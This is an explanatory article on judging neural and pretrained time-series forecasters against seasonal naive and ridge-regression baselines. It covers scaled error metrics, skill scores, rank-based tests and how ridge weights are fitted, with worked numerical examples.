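# Seasonal naive forecasts and ridge regression as baselines for judging neural forecasting models

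## What are a seasonal naive forecast and a linear forecast?

A seasonal naive forecast predicts a time series by repeating its last full cycle. With a daily cycle, for example, the forecast of electricity demand for 6 p.m. tomorrow is the demand at 6 p.m. today. A linear forecast computes each future value as a weighted sum of recent values, plus a constant. Neither method is new, and both require little computation. Researchers who build neural networks for forecasting use both methods as baselines, which are reference forecasts that a more elaborate method should beat before anyone concludes that it has captured something the simpler methods miss. Today, the main methods to test against these baselines are large pretrained networks, which their makers offer as ready-made forecasters for almost any kind of series.

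### The parts of a forecasting problem

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals. One example is hourly electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria, measured in megawatts (MW). The hourly values are averages of half-hourly readings. The user guide of skforecast, a Python library for forecasting, compares eight pretrained models on this series, and *t0* (2026), a paper that introduces another such model, uses newer data from it. The dataset also records temperature. When a dataset holds several series side by side, each is called a channel, so demand and temperature are separate channels here.

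Suppose it is midnight and a grid operator wants to forecast the next day's demand. The past values used for the forecast are the context, or look-back window, and L is its length. The number of future steps to forecast is the horizon, H. In the Victorian test, L is 500 hours, a little under three weeks, and H is 24. Demand falls at night and rises in the morning each day, so the series has a seasonal period, m, of 24 steps. ("Seasonal" in this literature refers to any repeating cycle, not just the seasons of the year.) An hourly series can also have a weekly period (m = 168), because weekends differ from working days, and a yearly period (m of about 8,760), because winter differs from summer.

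A single forecast from one midnight is weak evidence, since that day may bring a heat wave or a public holiday. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, points out that an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make the poorer of two models look better when the test has only one starting point. The usual remedy is a rolling evaluation, in which the tester makes a forecast from one starting point, scores it on what followed, moves the starting point forward, say by a day, and repeats with the same horizon. Each move also adds new data to the known past, and Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, note that the tester may refit the model on them. A seasonal naive forecast has nothing to refit, but the day it copies changes each time.

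### Copying the last value or the last cycle

The simplest forecast of all repeats the most recent value at every future step:

ŷ(t+h) = y(t)

Here t is the last time step of the context, h counts the steps into the future from 1 to H, y is a measured value and ŷ is a forecast. Forecasters call this last-value forecast the naive, no-change or random walk forecast. It works remarkably well for many economic and financial series, according to the textbook chapter *Some simple forecasting methods*. It is a poor choice for hourly demand, because a forecast made at midnight stays at the midnight level and misses the following evening's peak. Forecasting the average of the whole context also gives a flat line, at a different level. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter from another forecasting textbook, notes that the average is too low in the high season and too high in the low season.

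The seasonal naive forecast keeps the shape of the cycle. It repeats the last full seasonal period of the context:

ŷ(t+h) = y(t+h−m·k), where k is h/m rounded up

The formula needs k for horizons longer than one cycle. For the first m steps, k is 1 and the formula uses the value from one cycle earlier. For the next m steps, that value would itself lie in the future, so k rises to 2 and the formula goes back two cycles, to the same stretch of known data. Some textbooks instead write m(k+1), with k as the integer part of (h−1)/m, which selects the same values.

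For example, let m be 4 and the context be 10, 20, 30, 20, 12, 22, 30, 18, so that the last value is at position t = 8.

| Step ahead, h | k | Position copied, 8 + h − 4k | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 30 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |

The forecast for the next four steps is 12, 22, 30, 18, and the pattern repeats from the fifth step. The last-value forecast from the same context is 18, 18, 18, 18. Neither forecast uses the first four values.

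A seasonal naive forecast needs no training. Its only setting is the cycle length m, which the user has to supply. With m = 3, the same formula returns 22, 30, 18, 22, which is a poor forecast for a series with a four-step cycle. For series with two cycles, *Low-hanging fruit* suggests copying from whichever cycle causes the larger swings, or averaging the copies from both. The context must also hold at least m values. The 500 hours of context in the Victorian test are enough to copy the same hour from yesterday or last week, but not from last year.

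### Forecasting with a weighted sum

A linear forecast can draw on the whole context. For each future step it multiplies every past value by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant. For all the steps at once this is

ŷ = Wx + b

where x is the column of L context values, W is a matrix of weights with H rows and L columns, b is a column of H constants and ŷ is the column of H forecasts. The first row of W produces the forecast for the next step, the second row the forecast for the step after that, and so on. For Victoria's demand W has 24 rows and 500 columns, which makes 12,000 weights, plus 24 constants.

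The seasonal naive forecast is what comes out for one particular W. In the small example, with L = 8 and H = 4, it is this one, with every constant in b at zero:

```
0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
```

Multiplying the first row by the context keeps the fifth value, 12, and cancels the other seven. The second row keeps the sixth value, and so on down to 18. In general, row h has a one in column L + h − m·k and zeros everywhere else. The last-value forecast has the same form, with all its ones in the last column.

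Other weights give forecasts that copying the last cycle cannot. With weights of 0.5 in columns 1 and 5 of the first row, columns 2 and 6 of the second, and so on, the forecast is the average of the two cycles, which is 11, 21, 30, 19. TS-Arena's *Statistical Baselines*, a page from a public leaderboard for pretrained forecasters, lists this rule as the seasonal average. Weights can also correct for a change in level. One such rule copies the last cycle and adds to each value half the change from the value one cycle ago to the latest value. In the example, the latest value is 18 and the value four steps earlier is 20, so the correction is −1 and the forecast is 11, 21, 29, 17. For Victoria's demand, a rule like this would raise all of tomorrow's forecast if demand tonight were higher than last night.

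Ridge regression fits the linear model's 12,000 weights to past data, using a formula that keeps the squared errors small while penalising large weights. The model can match the seasonal naive forecast because copying past values is one possible choice of these weights. Whether the fitted weights do as well on new data depends partly on how much history they were fitted to.

The weights in W don't change with circumstances, so the same weights apply in a mild week in April and in a heat wave. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) contrasts this with the transformer, the neural architecture behind many pretrained forecasters. A transformer's attention mechanism recomputes the weights on past values from the context, so the same trained network can weight them quite differently when the context has a steady trend than when it has a strong cycle.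 If a neural model does no better than a good W on some series, being able to change the weights has not helped it on those series.

### Three kinds of neural forecaster

Neural forecasters differ in the data that determined their weights, and a comparison with a baseline means something a little different for each kind.

Until recently, researchers normally trained a forecasting model on the dataset they wanted to forecast. As Chen and Wang describe it, they picked a model, estimated its parameters on that data and estimated them again as new data came in. Darts' *Fine-Tuning PyTorch Models and Foundation Models*, a guide to a Python forecasting library, gives the neural networks N-BEATS and TiDE as examples of models trained this way. A linear model can learn from exactly the same history as these networks, so neither has a data advantage when they are compared.

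A pretrained forecaster, or time series foundation model, gets its weights from one long training run on a large and mixed collection of series. Its user can then apply it zero-shot, which means giving it the context of a new series and getting a forecast without changing the weights. Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and TiRex all work this way. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026) argues that these models change how organisations produce forecasts, since one model can replace the building and tuning of many, but that they have not yet been shown to improve accuracy in general. The seasonal naive forecast is the natural counterpart to a zero-shot model because it also needs only the context (and a value for m). A linear model usually needs to fit its weights to some history of the target series, which gives it an advantage the zero-shot model doesn't have.

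"Zero-shot" describes only the procedure, though. Chen and Wang treat it as a separate question whether the pretraining data left out the target series. The pretraining corpus of GIFT-Eval, a public forecasting benchmark, contains Victoria's demand series twice, according to *t0*, and many public models train on this corpus. For those models, a zero-shot test on Victorian demand from 2014 may be a test on data they were trained on, which is called contamination. The real series in the corpus all end before 2022, so it cannot contain demand from 2024.

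The third option is fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training the pretrained model on the target dataset. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) compares the same models with and without fine-tuning on four datasets, including hospital billing and the treatment of sepsis. Most of the models beat both baselines zero-shot. The seasonal naive forecast was the better baseline on three of the four datasets by mean absolute error. Fine-tuning generally lowered the models' errors further, but the gains varied between datasets, and in some cases the forecasts got worse.

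### Why an error figure needs a baseline

Suppose a new model forecasts Victoria's demand with a mean absolute error of 400 MW, meaning that it misses by 400 MW on average. That number alone isn't enough to judge the model, because some periods are harder to forecast than others. *t0* gives the error of copying the previous day on two sets of test data. On the data from 2014 it is 330.6 MW, so the new model would be about a fifth worse than a rule with no training at all. On the data from 2024, which was harder to forecast, it is 614.6 MW, so the new model would be about a third better. Dividing a model's error by a naive forecast's error adjusts for this difference in difficulty and also removes the units. MASE, a common accuracy measure, is a version of that idea.

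Charts of forecasts against actual values can mislead in much the same way. Hewamalage and colleagues simulated a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous value plus random noise, and ran three machine-learning methods on it in a rolling evaluation. The root mean squared error was 1.01 for a random forest, 1.00 for a support vector machine, 0.98 for a neural network and 0.96 for the last-value forecast. The three learned forecasts look accurate on a chart because they follow the series closely, but they do this by behaving much like the last-value forecast, which is the best possible forecast for a random walk.

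If each value of a series equals the value one cycle earlier plus random noise, the seasonal naive forecast is the best possible one, as *Low-hanging fruit* notes. On such a series, a properly configured model can at best match it and will often do slightly worse. TS-Arena therefore seems to go too far in concluding from its baselines that when a pretrained model loses to the seasonal naive forecast, almost certainly either the model is misconfigured or the data are faulty.

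Forecasters were testing against naive methods long before neural networks became common. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) compared 24 methods on up to 1,001 yearly, quarterly and monthly series. Two of the methods were naive. "Naive 1" repeated the last value, and "Naive 2" removed the seasonal pattern, repeated the last value and then restored the pattern. The study tabulated how often each of them beat the other methods. Textbooks turned the practice into a rule. *Some simple forecasting methods* says that a method that cannot beat the simple ones "is not worth considering".

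Many entries fail that test. In the M5 competition of 2020, teams forecast Walmart's daily unit sales 28 days ahead. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that 48.4% of the 5,507 teams beat the last-value forecast and only 35.8% beat the seasonal naive one. Some of the entries were probably casual, since the contest was open to all and most teams submitted just once. Other teams failed because they didn't choose their best submission as their final one. If the organisers had scored each team's best submission, 48.8% would have beaten the seasonal naive forecast.

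## How is a forecast scored against a naive one?

Most scores that compare a model with the seasonal naive forecast divide the model's error by a naive forecast's error. They differ in whether the naive error comes from past data or from the test period, and in how they combine results from many series. These choices sometimes affect which model scores better.

### Dividing by past errors

An older way to make errors comparable across series is to divide each error by the actual value, which gives a percentage. This fails when the actual value is zero. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) gives monthly returns on Disney shares and monthly sales of a lubricant as examples of ordinary series that contain zeros. Percentages also favour low forecasts. *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) repeats an example from earlier work in which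 values are spread evenly between 10 and 50. A forecast of 30 has the smallest average error, but a forecast of 22 has a lower average percentage error.

Hyndman and Koehler proposed dividing by the average error of a naive forecast on past data instead, and called the result the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. They used the last-value forecast, one step ahead. For seasonal series, the textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* uses the seasonal naive forecast, and this is the version that benchmarks of pretrained forecasters usually report:

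```
MASE       = test error / past error
test error = average of |y(t+h) − ŷ(t+h)|  over h = 1, ..., H
past error = average of |y(i) − y(i−m)|    over i = m+1, ..., L
```

Here i is the position in the context. The past error is an average over L−m terms, because the first m values have no value one cycle earlier to compare with. For Victoria's demand, with 500 hours of context and a daily cycle, this is 476 terms.

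In the earlier example, the context is 10, 20, 30, 20, 12, 22, 30, 18 and the cycle is four steps long. Copying the first cycle would have missed the second by 2, 2, 0 and 2, so the past error, which is the average of these misses, is 1.5. The next four values in this example are 14, 26, 33 and 21, and a rival model had forecast 13, 24, 31 and 19.

| Step | Actual | Seasonal naive | Its error | Rival | Its error |
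|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 12 | 2 | 13 | 1 |
| 2 | 26 | 22 | 4 | 24 | 2 |
| 3 | 33 | 30 | 3 | 31 | 2 |
| 4 | 21 | 18 | 3 | 19 | 2 |
| Mean | | | 3.0 | | 1.75 |

The seasonal naive forecast has a MASE of 3.0/1.5 = 2.0 and the rival has 1.75/1.5 = 1.17, so the rival is clearly more accurate, even though its MASE is above 1. A MASE above 1 means only that the model's errors on the test data were larger than the naive forecast's errors on past data. The test period here was harder to forecast than the past, and this raised the seasonal naive forecast's errors more than the rival's.

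This also happens with real data. *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (Toner, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports MASE values between 1.18 and 2.81 for the seasonal naive forecast on four datasets from Huawei's cloud service, although that forecast beat all six pretrained models tested.

RMSSE, the root mean squared scaled error, is the same ratio with squared errors. It divides the mean squared error on the test data by the mean squared seasonal naive error on past data, and then takes the square root. In the example it is 1.78 for the seasonal naive forecast and 1.04 for the rival. Squaring gives large misses more weight. It also changes the ideal forecast from the median of the possible outcomes, which minimises the expected absolute error, to the mean, which minimises the expected squared error. Ridge regression fits its weights by minimising squared errors,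 so MASE puts it at a slight disadvantage on skewed data.

### Which past?

Studies differ in how much past data they use for the denominator. Toner and colleagues use only the context, which is 520 five-minute steps. A daily cycle is 288 steps, so this leaves 232 terms to average. In *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) average over the whole history before each forecast.

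The difference can be large. Suppose the example series had a more erratic cycle, 16, 28, 24, 26, just before the context. Including it adds four differences, 6, 8, 6 and 6, which raise the past error from 1.5 to 4.0. The MASE of the seasonal naive forecast falls from 2.0 to 0.75 and the rival's falls from 1.17 to 0.44, although neither forecast has changed. Hyndman and Koehler's original denominator, the one-step error of the last-value forecast, would be 9.7 on the eight-step context and give MASE values of 0.31 and 0.18. So MASE values from two studies are comparable only if both define the denominator the same way.

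The amount of history used to calculate the denominator can't change which model is better on one series from one starting point, because both models' errors are divided by the same number. It can change the ranking when a tester averages over many series or starting points. With a short context, the denominator follows recent conditions, so forecasts made after a calm stretch count for more in the average. Using the whole history gives a steadier denominator but may include years when the series behaved differently.

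### Relative scores and skill scores

A relative score avoids this problem by dividing a model's error by the seasonal naive forecast's error on the same test data. A relative score below 1 does mean the model beat the baseline. The rival's relative score is 1.75/3.0 = 0.58. Dividing its MASE by the baseline's MASE gives the same number, because both are scaled by the same past error, which cancels.

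The skill score is one minus the relative score, so the rival has a skill score of 42%. More generally, *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) explains that a skill score is the gain over a reference forecast as a share of the gain a perfect forecast would bring. A perfect forecast has an error of zero, so the rival achieves 42% of the possible improvement over the baseline. The scale is asymmetric, since halving the baseline's error gives a skill score of 50% but doubling it gives −100%.

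A skill score also depends on the reference forecast. In the example, the last-value forecast, which is 18 at every step, has a mean error of 7.5, and the rival's skill score against it is 77%. The benchmark fev-bench uses the seasonal naive forecast as its reference, while *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which tests forecasts that take account of interventions, uses the last-value forecast.

### Averaging over many tasks

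A benchmark has to combine dozens of relative scores into one number, and the arithmetic mean is a poor way to do this because it favours the baseline. Davydenko and Fildes show this with a model that halves the baseline's error on one task and doubles it on another. Its relative scores are 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which makes the model look worse than the baseline. Their criticism also applies to MASE, because averaging MASE over many series is also an arithmetic mean of ratios.

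The geometric mean multiplies the R relative scores together and takes the R-th root. For 0.5 and 2 it is exactly 1. The two means can also rank models differently, as in this invented case with two tasks:

| Model | Relative score, task 1 | Relative score, task 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1.60 | 0.925 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Model B is better by the arithmetic mean and Model A by the geometric mean. Suppose the benchmark switches its baseline to the last-value forecast, which has half the seasonal naive forecast's error on task 1 and twice its error on task 2. Model A's relative scores become 0.5 and 0.8, and Model B's become 1.6 and 0.4. The arithmetic means are now 0.65 for Model A and 1.0 for Model B, so Model A leads, although neither model has changed. The geometric means are still 0.63 and 0.80. The choice of baseline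 never affects a ranking by geometric mean, which is one of the reasons Shchur and colleagues give for using that mean.

fev-bench's procedure has four steps. It averages a model's error over all the starting points of a task, divides by the seasonal naive forecast's error on that task, takes the geometric mean over the 100 tasks and subtracts the result from one. Before averaging, it limits every ratio to between 0.01 and 100. If a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, the benchmark gives it the seasonal naive forecast's error there, which is a relative score of 1. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-Eval*, similarly combine results over 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon.

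One very good result can hide many bad ones in a geometric mean. A model with a relative score of 0.01 on one task and 2 on six others has a geometric mean of 0.94, so it gets a positive skill score even though its error is double the baseline's on six of the seven tasks. The geometric mean also doesn't measure total error. If the seasonal naive forecast misses by 100 MW on each of the two invented tasks, Model A's errors add up to 185 MW and Model B's to 160 MW, so a company that pays for every megawatt of error should prefer Model B.

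Davydenko and Fildes show that the same changes to a forecast can look seriously harmful, neutral or slightly helpful, depending on the error measure. They studied monthly sales forecasts for 412 household and personal care products, which staff at the manufacturer often adjusted by hand. Across the 3,394 adjustments that raised a forecast, the average percentage error went from 39% to 62%, MASE stayed at 0.97, and the geometric mean of the error ratios showed a 4% improvement.

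### Scoring a range of outcomes

Many pretrained forecasters produce quantiles as well as a single value for each step, often at nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The forecast at level 0.9 is a value that the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. The quantile loss scores a forecast ŷ at level q as follows:

```
2 · q · (y − ŷ)        if the actual value y is above the forecast
2 · (1 − q) · (ŷ − y)  if it is below
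```

Suppose the forecast for Victoria's demand at level 0.9 is 6,000 MW. The loss is 180 if demand turns out to be 6,100 MW and 20 if it is 5,900 MW. Outcomes above the forecast should be rare at this level, so the loss penalises them nine times as heavily. At level 0.5, the loss is the absolute error.

*TimeRSI* (2026), a paper on deploying pretrained forecasters with AI agents, defines weighted quantile loss (WQL) as the sum of the quantile losses over all levels, steps and series, divided by the number of levels times the sum of the absolute actual values. This denominator makes WQL depend on how far a series is from zero. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested eleven probabilistic forecasters on daily exchange rates and found WQL values of only 0.003 to 0.005, but MASE values of about 2.4 or more. Exchange rates move little relative to their level,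 so even a poor forecast is off by a small fraction of the actual value. When a dataset contains several series, those with large values also dominate the sum. fev-bench therefore prefers the scaled quantile loss, which divides each series' loss by its past seasonal naive error, as MASE does.

A seasonal naive forecast is at a disadvantage on quantile loss because copying the last cycle produces one value per step and no range. If the tester uses the copied value at all nine levels, the average loss is the same as the absolute error, so the baseline's score includes no credit for estimating uncertainty. In the first step of the example, the copied value is 12 and the actual value is 14, so the losses run from 0.4 at level 0.1 to 3.6 at level 0.9, with an average of 2.0.

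If a model has the same middle forecast as the baseline but also the right spread around it, and the errors follow a normal distribution, its expected quantile loss is about 23% lower while its MASE is the same. It would get a skill score of 23% for its intervals alone. Testers can reduce this advantage by giving the baseline a range based on its past errors. A simple range may still have the same width on a quiet night as on a volatile evening, so a model that adjusts the width keeps some advantage.

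Published scores fit this pattern. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) reports skill scores on fev-bench of 35.5% on MASE and 47.3% on scaled quantile loss. The gap is wider on GIFT-Eval, with 30.2% on MASE and 51.4% on WQL, but part of it may come from WQL's different weighting of large and small series. On fev-bench both scores use the same denominator, so better intervals are the more likely explanation. The MASE score is the one that shows whether a model's central forecast is better than the seasonal naive one.

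### When the denominator is almost zero

MASE divides by the naive forecast's error on past data, so it is undefined for a series that repeats perfectly, where that error is zero. A series that almost repeats is a worse problem, because MASE still gives a score but the tiny divisor can make it very large.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found this problem in Danish electricity data. One of the 47 series recorded hydropower generation in an area with essentially no hydropower, and every value was zero except for a single reading of 0.000001. Their models received up to 2,016 hours of past data, so the past error was an average over about 1,990 differences. Only the two differences involving that reading were nonzero, so the past error was about 0.000000001. Two neural models forecast a small positive amount instead of zero, and their MASE values on this series were 400 million and 60 million. This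 raised each model's mean MASE across all 47 series to the order of a million, although their forecasts for the other 46 were unremarkable.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi dropped any series with fewer than three distinct values in its past data, a rule that removed only this series. A filter that compares the past error with the size of the series would have missed it, because its past error, though tiny, is about twice the series' average.

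fev-bench's limit on ratios would have contained the damage, though not removed it. A relative score capped at 100 on one task out of 100 raises the geometric mean by about 5% compared with a score of 1. Shchur and colleagues also checked that none of their tasks had a past error close to zero. The risk is greatest for series with long runs of identical values, such as the sales of a product that few people buy.

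### Comparing ranks instead of errors

Ranks are a more general protection against extreme values. The tester ranks the models from best to worst on each series, then averages each model's rank over all the series. Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared 13 forecasters, so no model could place lower than 13th on the hydropower series. One series out of 47 can change an average rank by at most 12/47, or about 0.26. Their conclusions from the ranks for this group were the same with and without the hydropower series.

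Average ranks differ a little by chance even when all the models are equally good. The Friedman test checks whether they differ more than that. For M models and N series it computes

χ² = 12N / (M(M+1)) · Σ (average rank − (M+1)/2)²

where the sum runs over the models and (M+1)/2 is the average rank each would have if they were equally good. Suppose three models have average ranks of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. With 10 series the statistic is 5.0, below the usual 5% threshold of 5.99 for three models, so the differences could well be chance. With 20 series and the same average ranks it is 10.0, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

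The Friedman test can show that some models differ, but not which ones. The Nemenyi test identifies them by setting a minimum gap between two models' average ranks. With three models and 20 series, that minimum is about 0.74, so the first model is reliably better than the third, but the test can't separate either from the second.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares two models at a time. It takes the difference between their errors on each series, ranks these differences by size, and checks whether the large ones mostly favour the same model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used it to compare the best model in each group with every other model. Any of a dozen comparisons could give a false positive, so they also applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. They preferred the Wilcoxon test to the t-test because a few very large MASE values can distort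 a t-test.

All three tests treat the series as independent, but often they aren't. GIFT-Eval's 97 combinations come from only 23 datasets, and many differ only in frequency or horizon. A test that treats all 97 as independent will overstate how certain the result is.

Ranks also discard the size of the errors, which is one reason Hyndman and Koehler left them out of their comparison. Suppose a model's error is 1% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's on 60 tasks and twice as large on the other 40. The model has the better average rank, but its skill score is −31%.

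Their other reason was that ranks depend on which models take part. Suppose Model A beats Model B on three of five series, so their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6. A third model then enters and comes last on those three series and between A and B on the other two. Model A's average rank is now 1.8 and Model B's is still 1.6, so Model B leads. The win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, has the same problem because it is the average rank on a different scale.

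Shchur and colleagues take the size of the errors into account and also measure the role of chance. They draw 100 tasks at random from their 100, allowing repeats, and compute one model's skill score relative to another on those tasks. They do this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. If the whole range is above zero, the first model's advantage doesn't depend on a few favourable tasks.

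## How does ridge regression produce a forecast?

To fit a linear model by ridge regression, a forecaster cuts the history into many short examples, each with a run of values (the context) and the values that followed it. A formula then gives the weights that fit these examples best while staying small. The calculation involves no random starting point or repeated training, so the same history and settings always give the same weights.

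### Cutting the history into examples

Each example, or window, is a run of L + H consecutive values. The first L are the context, and the last H are the target, which is what a perfect forecast from that context would have been. The next window starts one step later. With L = 4 and H = 2, the eight-value series used earlier (10, 20, 30, 20, 12, 22, 30, 18) gives three windows:

```
X (contexts)       Y (targets)
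10 20 30 20        12 22
20 30 20 12        22 30
30 20 12 22        30 18
```

The contexts form a matrix X with one row per window, and the targets form a matrix Y. A history of T steps contains N = T − L − H + 1 windows, because the last context must end H steps before the history does.

### From squared error to a formula

The forecasts for all the windows together are XWᵀ, where Wᵀ is the weight matrix W with its rows and columns swapped. Leaving out the constants for the moment, ridge regression minimises

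‖Y − XWᵀ‖² + λ‖W‖²

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of all the entries. The first term is the total squared error over every window and horizon step. The second is the penalty, and λ sets its strength.

The small example shows why a penalty helps. For the next step there are three targets and four weights, so infinitely many sets of weights reproduce all three targets exactly, and squared error alone can't choose among them. Even with more windows than weights, neighbouring values in a series are often so similar that large positive and negative weights nearly cancel, and a small change in the data can then change the weights a lot. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the penalty makes the weights slightly biased, but they may vary much less from one sample of data to another.

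At the minimum, a tiny change in any weight leaves the total unchanged, so the derivative with respect to every weight is zero:

```
−2Xᵀ(Y − XWᵀ) + 2λWᵀ = 0
     (XᵀX + λI) Wᵀ   = XᵀY
                Wᵀ   = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY
```

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Hoerl and Kennard proposed this solution in 1970.

The formula works only if XᵀX + λI has an inverse. XᵀX alone has none in the small example, because three windows can't determine four weights. A square matrix has an inverse unless one of its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches vectors in particular directions) is zero. The eigenvalues of XᵀX are never negative, and adding λ to the diagonal raises each of them by λ. As *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) points out, the smallest eigenvalue is then at least λ, so the inverse always exists.

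To include the constants b, the forecaster subtracts each column's average from X and Y, fits the weights, and sets b so that the forecast from the average context is the average target. The penalty normally doesn't apply to b. If λ is very large, the weights are close to zero and every forecast is close to the average of the past targets.

### One matrix for the whole horizon

Each column of Wᵀ holds the weights for one horizon step and depends on only one column of Y. The L × L matrix XᵀX + λI depends only on the contexts, so it is the same for every step. A computer can therefore factorise it once, splitting it into two triangular matrices that make the equations easy to solve, and reuse them for all H steps. With L = 520, the factorisation takes about 47 million arithmetic operations, and solving for each horizon step takes about half a million more. Repeating the factorisation for each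 of 336 steps would take nearly 16 billion operations.

The matrix is also easy to keep up to date. XᵀX is a sum with one term per window, so each new window just adds a term, and XᵀY grows in the same way. The forecaster doesn't need to keep the old windows. Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, update the inverse itself. Their system fits a linear model while a pretrained forecaster is in use and takes a weighted average of the two forecasts, with weights that depend on how well each has done so far. When M new windows arrive, with contexts X_M, a result called the Woodbury identity turns the old inverse, A⁻¹, into the new one:

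A⁻¹ − A⁻¹X_Mᵀ (I + X_M A⁻¹ X_Mᵀ)⁻¹ X_M A⁻¹

The only new matrix to invert is M × M, which takes less computation than inverting the L × L one when M is smaller than L. Lee and colleagues also fit their model to Fourier transforms of the windows and drop the highest frequencies, which makes the matrices even smaller.

The model can train on a window only after the last value of its target has arrived. With a horizon of 336 five-minute steps, the newest context the model can learn from ended 28 hours ago.

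### The size of a real problem

In their study of Huawei's cloud data, Toner and colleagues used ridge regression with a context of 520 steps and horizons of up to 336 steps. At the longest horizon, each channel has 520 × 336 = 174,720 weights. Each dataset has 8,640 time steps (30 days of five-minute readings), which contain 8,640 − 520 − 336 + 1 = 7,785 windows.

The model has about 20 weights for every measurement in the channel, but it fits each horizon step separately. Each fit has 520 weights and 7,785 windows, or about 15 windows per weight. These windows provide much less information than the same number of independent examples would, because neighbouring contexts share 519 of their 520 values and the whole history covers only 30 daily cycles.

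In a rolling evaluation, the model also has to begin with much less data. Toner and colleagues refitted their model every 200 steps on everything seen so far. The first window isn't complete until step 856, so if the refits fall on multiples of 200, the first useful one comes at step 1,000, when the model has 145 windows from which to estimate 520 weights. Before its first fit, the model makes the seasonal naive forecast. Refitting this often takes little computing time. On a dataset with 17 channels and a horizon of 336, the whole evaluation took 39 seconds on two ordinary processors, compared with 28 seconds for the seasonal naive forecast.

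### How strong is a penalty of 0.5?

Toner and colleagues set λ to 0.5 in all their experiments. A model with one lag and no constant shows what such a number does. Its only weight is

w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

where x is the context value, y is the target and the sums run over all the windows. If both sums are 10, the weight without a penalty is 1, which is the last-value forecast. With λ = 0.5 it is 10/10.5 = 0.95, and with λ = 10 it is 10/20 = 0.5. With a thousand times as many similar windows, both sums would be 10,000, and even λ = 10 would leave the weight at 0.999.

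The sums in the cloud example are large. Toner and colleagues divide each channel by its running standard deviation before fitting, so the average squared value is about 1 or more. The sum of squares over 7,785 windows is therefore roughly 7,785 or more for each position in the context, and adding 0.5 changes it by less than 0.01%.

The penalty can also be treated as extra data. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) describes Marquardt's interpretation of ridge regression as ordinary least squares with fictitious observations added, all with a target of zero. For the cloud example, this takes 520 fictitious windows, each with a single nonzero value of √0.5, or about 0.71. They add 260 to the total sum of squares of the contexts, while the real windows contribute about 4 million.

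A weak penalty still matters for some patterns in the data. Any context can be written as a weighted sum of L patterns that are uncorrelated across the windows, such as a slow daily wave or a rapid flicker. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) shows that ridge regression multiplies the least-squares fit along each pattern by d²/(d² + λ), where d² is the sum of squares that the pattern contributes over all the windows. With λ = 0.5, a pattern with a d² of 1,000 keeps 99.95% of its fit, and one with a d² of 0.5 keeps half. So this penalty stabilizes the fit where the data contain almost no information, but it does little to reduce the effect of ordinary noise.

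The effect of a given λ also depends on the units of the data. If every value in the series is multiplied by c, a penalty of λ on the new data has the same effect as λ/c² on the old. Converting Victoria's demand from megawatts to gigawatts divides the values by 1,000, so λ = 0.5 on the gigawatt data is equivalent to λ = 500,000 on the megawatt data. Without a penalty, the weights would be the same in both units. The effect of λ also changes if the software minimises the average squared error per window instead of the total. With 7,785 windows, λ = 0.5 in such a program is equivalent to about 3,900 in the formula above.

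A published λ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the data and the number of windows. In one of the ridge fits in *TS-RSI*, Miao, Yang and Cai (2026) set λ to a multiple of the average diagonal entry of the matrix. That average grows with the scale and amount of data, so λ adjusts to both. Inputs in different units, such as demand and temperature, also need separate scaling. *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting* (2026) standardises each input by its mean and standard deviation so that the penalty applies equally to all of them. A model that uses only the past of one series can use a single scale, because the columns of X contain nearly the same values shifted by a step.

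### Shrinking towards the seasonal naive forecast

Pulling the weights towards zero makes little sense for a series with a strong cycle, because it pulls the forecast towards a flat line. An alternative is to penalise the distance from S, the weight matrix of the seasonal naive forecast, which has a single one in each row:

‖Y − XWᵀ‖² + λ‖W − S‖²

This looks like a new problem, but the old formula solves it. Let D = W − S be the correction to the seasonal naive weights. The errors then become

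Y − XWᵀ = (Y − XSᵀ) − XDᵀ

The part in brackets, E = Y − XSᵀ, contains the errors that the seasonal naive forecast would have made on the past windows. The problem is now ordinary ridge regression with E as the target:

```
Dᵀ       = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀE
forecast = seasonal naive forecast + Dx
```

This version factorises the same matrix as before, so it takes almost no extra computation. As λ grows, the forecast approaches the seasonal naive forecast instead of a flat line. As λ shrinks towards zero, both versions approach ordinary least squares, provided the data determine all the weights.

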